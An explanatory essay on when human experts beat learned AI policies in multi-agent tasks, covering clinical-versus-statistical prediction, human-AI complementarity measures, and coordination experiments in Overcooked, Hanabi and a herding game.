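# When human experts outperform learned policies in tasks with many interacting agents

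## What it means for human judgement to beat a learned policy

Drivers, negotiators, air traffic controllers and football coaches all make decisions that depend on what someone else is about to do. Researchers have built software to make these decisions or to advise the people who do. Most of this software estimates how good each available action is and picks the one it rates highest. Software of this kind has beaten the strongest human players at chess, Go and poker. In some other tasks where several people or machines act on one another, experienced people have made better decisions than the software, especially where relevant data are scarce. The size, source and duration of this advantage are disputed. A large body of evidence, mostly from psychology and medicine, also suggests that human judgement should lose.

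### Merging at roadworks

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose roadworks close one lane of a motorway, so two streams of cars must merge. A driver in the closing lane sees a gap in the other lane and either moves into it or waits. "Go if the gap is longer than two cars, otherwise wait" is a crude policy for this choice. A learned policy also determines which action to take, but it comes from training on data or simulated experience, and no one needs to have written it in words.

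Now put some invented numbers on the choice, counting one point lost for each second of delay. Waiting for the next gap costs 10. Going now costs 2 if the driver behind the gap eases off, and 30 if that driver closes up and everybody has to brake. If p is the probability that the other driver eases off, then:

V(go) = −2p − 30(1 − p) = 28p − 30

V(wait) = −10

Going is better whenever p is above 20/28, or about 0.71. V is a value function, which estimates how much future reward, or what chance of winning, follows from a situation or an action. A value-driven algorithm is software that chooses the action with the highest estimated value, whether it learned the estimate or computed it.

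The arithmetic is simple. The difficulty is p, which depends on another driver, who is watching the first car for signs of what it will do. Merging is therefore a multi-agent task, one in which the result of one party's action depends on what other people or machines do. If an engineer measured p as 0.8 among ordinary drivers and then released a fleet of cars that try to merge into every gap, other drivers would soon notice and respond differently, which would change p.

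Engineers often train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Errors on a real motorway are dangerous, so most of the training for driving happens in simulation, which has to include other drivers. These can be copies of the program itself, which is called self-play, or human proxies, which are programs that imitate people during training or testing.

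The choice matters because merging depends on a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which works only if the other drivers follow it too. Cars can take turns, or whichever car is slightly ahead can always go first. Copies of a program that practise only with one another may settle on the second convention and merge well together, but badly with people who take turns.

### Situated cognition, and how it differs from knowing more

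A human driver in the same situation rarely decides in advance. The driver edges over a little, sees whether the other car slows or perhaps flashes its headlights, and then completes the move or backs off. This is an example of situated cognition, which is thinking that draws on the setting, the tools and the other people present as well as on a plan or model made beforehand.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that plans derive from situated action, which consists of "necessarily ad hoc responses to the actions of others" and to the circumstances of the moment. She was opposing the planning account, in which people act by carrying out plans and understand one another by recognising each other's plans. Two parties succeed, she argued, less by reading each other's intentions correctly than by detecting and repairing their misunderstandings as they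 go. In the 1987 book version, quoted in the University of Oslo lecture note *Planer og situert handling* (2023), Suchman compared a plan to a map. A traveller uses a map, but it would be absurd to think that the map controls the traveller's movements.

Suchman studied a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system stored a plan for making copies and registered only the user actions that changed the machine's state. When users made a mistake the plan did not cover, they tended to read the next instruction as a response to what they had just done, and neither they nor the system could detect the misunderstanding.

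Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, extended the idea from one person to a crew. Several sailors worked out the ship's position together using sighting instruments, a telephone line and a chart, and none of them did the whole computation alone. When the gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, each bearing needed extra arithmetic. Over the following bearings, the crew gradually settled into a new division of labour that nobody had designed.

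A more mundane explanation for any human advantage is that people have more information. The driver sees the worker waving cars through by hand, and the software does not. This will often account for the whole advantage, and it accounts for part of the photocopier's trouble. But the two explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them against each other.

Three experiments could test whether the human advantage comes from information or from situated cognition. In the first, the software gets a camera feed of the waving worker. The advantage should vanish if it came from information, but some of it should remain if it came from situated cognition, for as long as the software cannot edge over, signal and correct itself. In the second, an experienced driver sits in an office with the same video and is asked for a decision ten seconds ahead. The driver should do as well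 as before if information explains the advantage, but worse if Suchman's account is right. In the third, recordings replace the other cars. Recorded cars cannot respond to signals, so whatever people gain by signalling should disappear even though they see everything they saw before.

Suchman and Hutchins described how people coordinate, but neither compared people's performance with a program's, so their work doesn't show that people coordinate better. Nothing in the theory rules out a program learning to probe and repair by practising with live partners. The theory only suggests where to look for a human advantage.

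### Better alone and better together

Claims that people "beat" software run together several different results. They are easier to separate in terms of loss, a number that measures how bad a set of decisions was (the share of wrong answers, for instance), so that lower is better. Let L_H be the average loss of the people working alone, L_AI that of the software alone, and L_team that of the two together on the same cases. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define complementarity as the case in which

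L_team < min(L_H, L_AI)

so that the team does better than the better of its two members. Augmentation is weaker. It requires only L_team < L_H, that people with software do better than people without it. And people are simply better alone when L_H < L_AI, which by itself implies nothing about what happens when the two work together.

All of these occur in practice. The experiments in the table come from a large collection in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives a quality rating out of seven.

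| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation, no complementarity |
| Classifying images, with a model assigning each image to itself or a person | 67% | 75% | 84% | Complementarity; software better alone |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Complementarity; people better alone |
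| Summarising online posts | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | People better alone, and best left alone |

In the hotel review task, people did 14 percentage points better with the software's help than without it, but the software alone did 18 points better than unaided people. Results like this often pass for success, even though people using the software did worse than the software alone.

Complementarity is possible only when the person and the software make different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 decisions, of which the software gets 13 wrong and the person 15. Both are wrong on only 5. A team that chose the correct answer whenever either member had it would therefore make 5 errors, 8 fewer than the software alone. It might make even fewer if the two found new answers by discussing cases.

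In the example, the actual team makes 9 errors. It gets right 3 of the 8 cases that only the person had right and 3 of the 5 that both had wrong, but it gets wrong 2 that the software had right. The software alone makes 13 errors, so the team shows complementarity, with a gain of 4 errors out of a possible 13.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues for a stricter standard, at least where the stakes are high. (Ferrario's "multi-agent" refers to several people or programs predicting the same thing, not to parties whose actions affect one another.) The usual definition averages each member's loss over all cases and takes the smaller average. Ferrario takes the smaller loss in each case and then averages those. In the example, this means comparing the team's 9 errors with 5 instead of 13, so the team fails.

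Ferrario proves that a team that only selects one of its members' answers can never pass this test, because the test compares the team with a perfect selector. This result applies to pure deferral, in which the software passes a decision to a person, or a person passes one to the software, according to a rule. It also applies to an override, in which a person replaces the software's decision with another, if the person chooses an answer that a team member has already given. For most practical purposes the looser definition is more useful, because an organisation choosing between a person, a program and a team does not have a perfect selector.

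Hemmer and colleagues attribute the different mistakes humans and models make to either having different information or processing the same information differently. Situated cognition doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a driver who edges over to see what is happening produces information that did not exist until the car moved.

### The odds against human judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether experts or simple formulas better predict outcomes such as relapse, success at college or response to treatment. By then about 20 studies had compared the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them.

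These formulas were simple. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades using an interview and a thick file that included personality and aptitude scores. An equation with two variables, a test score and the school record, did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

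The counsellors' extra information is typical. Grove and Meehl report the first results of a meta-analysis of 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. In most of those studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had that advantage over the experts. Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the experts.

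The 8 studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they did not show what kind of problem suits experts. Experience also made little or no difference. The full publication, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%.

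Experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which is some evidence against the expectation that presence and conversation help. However, the interviewers in these studies were forecasting a distant outcome, not trying to bring one about while interacting with the person.

Why should the result be so lopsided? Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the contest settle it almost by definition. Sort people into groups with identical recorded data x. Let n_x be the size of a group, N the total, and q_x the share of the group for whom the outcome happened. If a prediction p earns a penalty S(p, 1) when the outcome happens and S(p, 0) when it does not, the average penalty is

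Σ_x (n_x / N) · [ q_x · S(p, 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p, 0) ]

and a forecaster can minimise it one group at a time. The best prediction for each group depends only on q_x and on the penalty. With a squared-error penalty, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if not, the best prediction is q_x itself. So if past rates resemble future ones, nobody restricted to the same data can do better on average than a careful count of past cases. Judges who score by averages have already chosen the statistician.

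But Recht is explicit that this argument requires a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a population that does not change much. All three conditions are harder to meet in multi-agent tasks. For example, a negotiation has no short list of outcomes, and a hand wave at roadworks may not appear in any dataset.

Most importantly, q_x must stay fixed while somebody acts on it. A psychiatrist's written estimate changes a parolee's chance of reoffending little, if at all. But the other driver's chance of yielding changes with every move of the merging car, which was the problem with p. The formula therefore loses its guarantee, but the human doesn't gain one, because the human faces the same changing probability.

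Meehl knew that a person may notice something no table contains. In the best-known example, which Recht retells, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the forecast to nearly zero.

Multi-agent tasks may contain many "broken legs", cases where an unusual fact justifies overriding the policy. Meehl argued that experts who say a case is different are making a prediction like any other, and that someone should count how often they are right. The counsellors with the thick files presumably saw many cases they took for exceptions, but most of those cannot have been real ones.

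### When people and software work together

Vaccaro and colleagues studied what happens when experts and formulas work together, whereas Meehl's successors had compared them. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, software alone and both together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

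On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people and software (95% confidence interval for the loss, −0.39 to −0.07). The average experiment thus showed augmentation without complementarity, as with the hotel reviews. Displaying the software's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although much of the research effort had gone into these features.

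The results differ depending on whether people or software did better alone, and that difference matters more here than the average. Where the software was better alone (249 effect sizes), the combination did worse than the software, with an average effect size of 0.54. Where people were better alone (121 effect sizes), the combination beat both, with an average effect size of 0.46. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. This is a hypothesis, and because nobody randomly assigned people to tasks they were good at, other differences between the tasks could explain the result. If the hypothesis holds for multi-agent tasks, a human advantage would also indicate where adding software helps.

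We cannot tell from the collection whether it holds there. Vaccaro and colleagues coded each task as creating or deciding and recorded the kind of data involved, but they did not record whether other parties' actions affected the result, so their coding cannot be used to count multi-agent tasks. The examples in their paper and in MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) suggest that such tasks were rare: fake reviews, satellite images, deepfakes, medical diagnoses and demand forecasts. When someone identifies a bird in a photograph, for example, their guess does not affect the correct answer.

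The experiments are also limited by their age. Every program in them is more than three years old by late 2026, and the share of tasks in which people are better alone has very probably shrunk since. The combinations trailed their better member by 0.56 in experiments published in 2020 and by 0.47 in 2021, but the difference was close to zero in 2022 and 2023.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

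Expert intuition can be valuable, and two psychologists who approached it from opposite directions have agreed on when. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions fast. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is regular enough to be predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities, which takes long practice with quick and clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good play reliably raises the chance of winning, even though any single hand may lose.

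A commuter who merges at the same roadworks every morning meets both conditions, regularity and plentiful feedback. A learned policy needs the same conditions and might meet them too. It can also practise on more merges in a night than a driver makes in a lifetime. People should therefore be expected to keep an advantage only where the task is regular enough for them to have learned something, but the experience they learned from is missing from the policy's data. It may be missing because nobody recorded it, because there was too little of it to train on, or because the simulated partners did not behave like real ones.

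Whether a given task lies in that territory depends on details that headlines leave out, and four questions bring most of them to light.

Studies can compare people and programs in three ways. The first compares a person with a program. The second compares a person using a program with each of them working alone, and only this comparison can show whether they complement each other. The third applies to cooperative tasks and compares a person and a program playing together with two people playing together.

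Whether human judgement beats a learned policy depends on the measure. Recht's argument shows how much the choice of an average decides the result in advance. A program can produce shorter average delays than a human expert and still cause the only pile-up of the year.

When human experts beat a learned policy, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much data the policy was trained on. A policy trained on a few hundred examples may have lost because it had too little data, rather than because the experts' judgement was better.

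The meaning of a human win or loss also depends on how skilled the people were. In the collection by Vaccaro and colleagues, 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from crowdworkers, who are paid by the task over the internet. Beating crowdworkers does not show that a program would beat an experienced air traffic controller. A program that loses to a world champion, however, may still be better than anyone who would actually be doing the job.

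## Cooking and herding games: machine partners trained without people

In a cooperative game every player gets the same score, so a program can play very well with one partner and be nearly useless with another. Researchers have studied this mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and Hanabi, a card game in which players help one another with hints. Whether a person does better with a machine or with another person depends heavily on who the machine practised with.

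### Why practice with a copy makes a bad partner

Picture a kitchen with a narrow corridor that runs in a ring around a central counter. Two cooks carry ingredients round it. If both walk clockwise, or both anticlockwise, the soup gets made. If they walk in opposite directions, they meet head-on and neither gets through. Give the pair 10 points for each trip on which their directions match and nothing when they don't:

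| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Program goes clockwise** | 10 | 0 |
| **Program goes anticlockwise** | 0 | 10 |

Neither direction is better in itself. All that counts is q, the probability that the partner goes clockwise:

V(clockwise) = 10q

V(anticlockwise) = 10(1 − q)

In self-play the partner is a copy, so q is also the program's own probability of going clockwise. Training starts with q near 0.5, where both directions are worth 5. Suppose clockwise trips happen to match slightly more often in the first few hundred games, and training raises q to 0.52. Clockwise is then worth 5.2 and anticlockwise 4.8, so the next update raises q again and widens the difference. This continues until q reaches 1. Meanwhile, the pair's average score, 10[q² + (1 − q)²], climbs from 5 to a perfect 10, so an engineer watching it would see nothing wrong.

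A second training run with different random numbers may drift the other way and finish with q = 0. That program also scores 10 with its copy, but the two trained programs score 0 when paired with each other. With people who go clockwise half the time, either program scores 5, the same as it scored with its copy before training.

A person would probably step back after the first collision. A program could learn to do that too, or to wait and see which way the partner is heading, which would earn close to 10 with anybody. But self-play rewards neither habit. Once q is close to 1, the copies stop colliding, so the program gets no more practice at handling collisions, and it gains nothing by watching a partner whose direction never varies.

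Self-play produced superhuman players of chess and Go even though it trains a program to expect others to play as it does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why by comparing two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner then plays correctly. If the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst possible result. A wrong assumption about the other player is therefore harmless or even helpful in chess, but harmful in a cooperative cooking game.

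### The Overcooked experiment of 2019

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to measure how much worse agents trained without people perform when they play with a person. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens, most of them to create a particular kind of difficulty.

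The researchers had crowdworkers play in pairs and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They trained an imitation program on half of these games to predict a person's next action. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it only in tests, as the human proxy.

Three kinds of partner then competed. The first trained by self-play. The second trained in a small population of programs, in which altered copies of the best kept replacing the worst. In most kitchens, the third, "human-aware" partner began with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the first imitator.

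With the human proxy, the first two did far worse than with their own kind, and struggled even to match a program that merely imitated people. The human-aware program did much better. Then 60 crowdworkers played all five kitchens, each with just one of the three programs. The human-aware program scored significantly higher than self-play (p = 0.01) and than the population (p < 0.01), though by less than it had with the proxy. The results varied by kitchen:

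| Kitchen | What makes it hard | How the human-aware program did with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks collide easily | Better than the other programs and than human pairs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to agree on a direction | Better than the other programs and than human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | Better than both from one starting position; training went poorly for the other |
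| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | About level with the better of the other programs |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | About level with the better of the other programs |

The statistical test in this experiment compared the three programs with one another, and the human pairs were there only for reference. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that machines cannot cooperate with humans, although people often cite it as proof. Where the comparison with human pairs is possible, a person with the human-aware program sometimes did better than two people, and that program had learned about humans from roughly eight games per kitchen.

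The comparison with human pairs is only rough. Carroll and colleagues excluded the weakest human pairs, those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which raised the human average. On the other hand, the pairs played games about three times as long and the researchers counted their points after 400 steps, so they had no reason to rush out a last soup before the count. The researchers also excluded 41 games in which participants seemed more interested in obstructing the program than in cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

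The self-play programs behaved as the payoff table predicts. In the ring kitchen, they usually travelled in one direction for a given part of the job and kept colliding with a partner who came the other way until the partner gave up. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and would wait there for their human partner to serve a soup while the human was filling the bottom pot.

The effect was weaker with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the program's habits during the game and moved out of its way, which the proxy could not do. That would be repair in Suchman's sense, all of it done by the human partner. Results from human proxies alone can therefore exaggerate how badly a program will do with people.

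### From one partner to many

Games played by people are expensive to collect, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to train a partner without them in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 programs separately by self-play, each from different random starting values, so that the programs would not all settle on the same convention. They saved each program untrained, half-trained and fully trained, then trained a new program by having it play with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new program had to adapt to them.

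Each of 114 online participants then played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play program delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play program, with a member of a population that had trained together, or with a program that had practised beside a human imitator (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play program. But the imitator was based on only five human games per kitchen, half of which Strouse and colleagues set aside for testing. Training with varied artificial partners therefore worked better than training with an imitator based on a small amount of human data, but a larger amount might have done better.

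Strouse and colleagues also trained a version of the program without the untrained and half-trained partners. It still practiced with 32 separately trained cooks and whatever conventions they had developed. But the number of deliveries it took part in per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained, more or less random partner.

This suggests that the payoff table is only part of the explanation. In the table, the partner walks competently in one of two directions. Real participants spent most of their time standing still, and a program trained only with expert partners has no practice working beside someone who does that. At least in these kitchens, variety in the training partners' skill seems to have mattered more than variety in their conventions.

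All 32 programs pursued the same reward, however, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so every program in the training pool makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions tries to cook tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play partner spoils it. Training with more random starting values would not help, because none of them would produce a program that makes tomato soup.

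The programs so far had also trained in the same kitchens where they would later meet people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether a program that trained in many kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that training in many environments helps but is not enough alone. They used a simple game in which two players must meet at one of two places. A program trained by self-play on many maps did well on new maps. When the partner was also new, it did about half as well as a program that had trained with many partners on many maps.

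Zhang and colleagues also examined their pool of self-play cooks and found an almost literal version of the payoff table. At one corner of the ring kitchen, when holding an onion, some of the programs preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Their own program learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which is hard to do without predicting the partner. It also adjusted to the partner's skill. In one situation, a pot near the program held one onion and a farther pot held two. The program put its onion in the nearer pot when it had a well-trained partner, who could be relied on to bring more, but took it to the farther pot when the partner was poorly trained, to make sure of one soup.

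In the test with people, 73 online participants each played one game with each of six programs, all in one of two kitchens. The new program earned the highest average score, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five programs had trained in exactly those two.

Programs still score lower with people than with other programs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports this from a test with 40 participants and attributes it to their uneven experience with Overcooked, which is plausible, since a beginner is slow with any partner. The newer work is less useful for comparing a machine partner with a second human, which is the more interesting comparison, because participants in the human tests run by Strouse and by Zhang played only with programs. The best evidence is still the 2019 experiment, in which a fairly crude program beat human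 pairs in some kitchens. Methods have improved a great deal since, so a good program is probably now at least as useful in these kitchens as a randomly chosen stranger.

People may keep an advantage over longer sessions. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs began an Overcooked session without a shared strategy and improved from one episode to the next. Pairs of one person and one program performed at a constant level, although how they divided the work varied.

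A guessing game gives some idea of how people manage this. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had groups of language models play a game for which they already had human data. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't see each other's guesses, but after each round they all get the same feedback, for instance that the total is 25 too high. If every player then subtracts 25, the total falls far below the target.

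Human groups tended to correct too little, and in groups of ten or more, about a fifth of the players kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer people to coordinate. Human groups also got faster over successive games. The models corrected too much, kept switching and mostly failed to improve. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for the best groups of models. Mixing different models in one group didn't help, so the problem was not simply that copies of the same model react alike.

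This is a modest win for people. Several of the model groups were faster than people when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low". The models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also well behind the best models of 2026.

### Hanabi and a small set of human games

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everybody's hand except their own. They must play cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect game scores 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0.

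Because hints are scarce, good players and programs both give them extra meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play programs that developed a code nobody would guess, in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Serious human players also use codes, but they can learn them without guessing. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes a community of players that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers.

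Can a program fit in with this community after seeing only a few of its games? Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a public test. They released 3,079 human games, of which 1,858 were for two players. From a much larger collection, which they kept private, they built human proxies. These first imitated people and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style. (Other researchers have used the same kind of penalty in the seven-player game Diplomacy and in simulated driving.) Most candidate programs then played 1,000 games with the proxies. These are the results for two players:

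| Partner of the human proxy | Human games behind it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Practice beside an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Practice beside an imitator | About 100,000 | 22.59 |
| Another human proxy | About 100,000 | 22.76 |

Carroll and colleagues had trained their program in the kitchens by having it practice with an imitator of human players. In this game, the same method scored more than 3 points lower with data from 1,858 games than with data from over fifty times as many. With the larger collection, the program was practically as good a partner for the proxy as another proxy. Scarce data therefore accounts for most of the shortfall in this game, at least for this method.

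Off-belief learning did better than training on the small set of human games, without using any human data. It starts with a player who takes each hint only for what it literally reveals, then builds cleverer play in stages, which prevents arbitrary codes like the red-and-yellow one. Fictitious Co-Play, which did so well in the cooking games, did poorly in Hanabi. Its pool of 36 self-play programs, each saved at four points in training, apparently falls far short of covering the codes that Hanabi players could use.

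For comparison, the people in the released two-player games averaged 23.37. That average somewhat overstates how well they play, since the lowest score in the set is 13 and so the set includes no games that ended in three mistakes. The proxies also only approximate people. In two-player games they predicted a human's actual move 63% of the time, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that validation through direct play with humans is still to come. The gap was wider with three players, where the best candidate averaged 14.62 and the proxies playing among themselves averaged 20.86. Off-belief learning was not included in the three-player version.

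Hanabi's human conventions are written down, so the game also allows a version of the test of whether people coordinate well because of information or because of situated cognition. If people coordinate well only because they have read the conventions, a program given the same text should catch up. Dizdarević and colleagues gave the conventions to the language model DeepSeek-R1, and its average two-player score rose from 5.43 to 9.91, which was still below plain self-play.

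In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), newer models wrote programs that played Hanabi with one of the same proxies. Claude Sonnet 5's programs averaged 11.1 without the basic conventions and 13.5 with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 4.9 to 1.4 when the conventions were added. The best result from any of the models was GPT-5.5's 13.7, without the conventions. Off-belief learning scored 19.7 with the same proxy.

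The text helps some language models but doesn't bring any of them close. This is only weak support for situated cognition, because the program trained on 100,000 human games did get close. The language models seem to have lacked practice in applying the conventions, which software can get plenty of when someone has recorded the games.

Language models also had trouble when they played only with themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compares them with 80,699 human games from a board-game website. The best models, o3 and Grok-3-mini, reached the lower quartile of human games but fell short of the median. Both models were old by late 2026.

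### Herding with three machine partners

The kitchen and card experiments measure a partner mainly by the team's score. A herding experiment from November 2026 measured something else, so it is easy to misread.

In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (2026), by bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, a person and a program herd three to five spherical cows into a circular zone at the centre of a field. A cow stands still until a herder comes within 10 metres and then moves away, so herders have to approach it from behind. The person has a first-person view of the field and sees the partner as a red capsule.

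All three machine partners moved in the same way. An equation fitted to human herders determined how each one turned:

φ″ = −bφ′ + ψ_goal + ψ_cow + Σ ψ_obstacle

Here φ is the herder's heading, φ′ is its turning speed and φ″ is the rate at which that speed changes. The first term, where b is a positive constant, smooths the turns. The second pulls the herder towards a point behind the chosen cow, and the third keeps it from running straight at the cow and scattering it too early. The last is a sum of pushes away from the other cows, the containment zone and the other herder.

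The equation leaves one thing open, which is the cow to go for. The partners differed only in how they chose it.

The first partner followed a rule that bin Kamruddin and colleagues had taken from people herding alone:

1. Start with the cow that is closest in angle to the herder, as seen from the centre of the zone.
2. After bringing in a cow, choose the next one by angle again, from the herder's new position.
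3. If two cows lie nearly in line with the zone (within 20 degrees), go to the farther one first and collect the nearer one on the way back.

In earlier trials with one herder and three cows, this rule predicted the order in which people took the cows about 79% of the time. For two herders, the researchers added a rule that the program should leave a cow to its partner if the partner is closer to it.

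The other two partners learned their choices by reinforcement learning. Both used the same small neural network and trained for 150 million steps. They received a tiny penalty for each step, a reward for each cow brought in and a penalty twice the size of that reward for each cow that escaped. Neither trained with people. One trained by self-play, and the other, "human-sensitive" type trained beside the rule-based herder, which served as a human proxy because its three rules were derived from people's behavior.

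Of the 62 students who took part, 22 worked with the rule-based partner, 20 with the human-sensitive one and 20 with the self-play one. The researchers told them to bring in the cows as quickly as possible. They analysed 18 trials per student and scored how closely each herder, human or machine, resembled people who had herded in human pairs. One score compared which cows a herder worked on and when, and the other compared the paths it took. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

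The rule-based partner came out as the most human-like. The table shows how far the learned partners fell below it.

| Resemblance to human pairs | Human-sensitive partner | Self-play partner |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cows, 3 cows | 0.014 lower | 0.022 lower |
| Choice of cows, 4 cows | No significant difference | 0.023 lower |
| Choice of cows, 5 cows | 0.029 lower | 0.060 lower |
| Paths, all trials | 0.069 lower | 0.118 lower |

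The order is perhaps too predictable, since a rule copied from human herders had a large advantage on a test of similarity to human herders. The comparison between the two learned types is more informative. Both had the same networks, rewards and amount of training, so the difference came from their training partners. Practising beside a human-like partner made the program more human-like, most clearly when there were five cows to choose from.

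The students behaved much the same whichever partner they had. Although bin Kamruddin and colleagues had predicted that people would herd most typically with the rule-based partner and least typically with the self-play one, the students' paths showed no such difference. Their choices of cow differed only in the five-cow trials, where students paired with the human-sensitive partner made the least typical choices. The self-play group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers suggest that people may have deferred to a partner that seemed capable or compensated for the self-play partner's odd choices, but they call the first idea speculative.

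Each trial ended when all the cows stood still in the zone, so every trial had a completion time. The researchers used completion times from training to select the two best programs of each learned type, but they report no completion times or other measure of success for the teams of students and machines. The rule-based partner did better on resemblance, but the published results don't show which partner helped teams finish faster. The self-play partner might have lost time by confusing people, or saved time by choosing cows in a better order than people do. The game logged all positions 50 times a second and the data are public, so someone could calculate which teams were faster.

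The paper's conclusion that simple rules "may remain an effective approach" to building partners for people therefore calls for caution, because the rules were effective at looking human, which may not make them easier to work with. The link is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Other work shows that people may not prefer the partner that produces the best team score. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and programs catch moving targets for a shared score. The programs were variants of one planning algorithm, and none of them learned. One ignored the human completely and often took targets that the person was already chasing. When there were few targets, this program produced the best team score, although people's own scores were lower with it than with any other partner. Participants chose it in only 20% of comparisons. They chose a variant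 that took more account of the person 65% of the time, and its team score was nearly as high. How evenly the two players had contributed predicted participants' choices, while neither player's own score made a noteworthy difference.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked partner with adjustable settings that encourage or discourage potting onions, plating soups and delivering them. With the settings hidden, it was a better partner than a program trained by self-play. Participants found it more effective and more enjoyable when they could set its behaviour themselves.

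An engineer could thus choose a different partner depending on whether the aim is more points, more human-like behaviour or happier users. Only the points are direct evidence of whether people decide better than a learned policy.

### Students, crowdworkers and experts

Almost none of the participants in these experiments were experts. Carroll, Strouse and Zhang recruited theirs online. The herders were students with an average age of 19, who took part for course credit. Experts might not have the same difficulties with a self-play partner as these participants did.

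The objection is right about any claim that experts outperform software, but it is weaker against claims about training. These experiments keep the game the same and use similar people while changing how the partner is trained, so a difference in team score is good evidence about the training. A ring-shaped kitchen and a player with no expertise are enough to show that a program can get a perfect score with a copy of itself and still block a human for half a minute.

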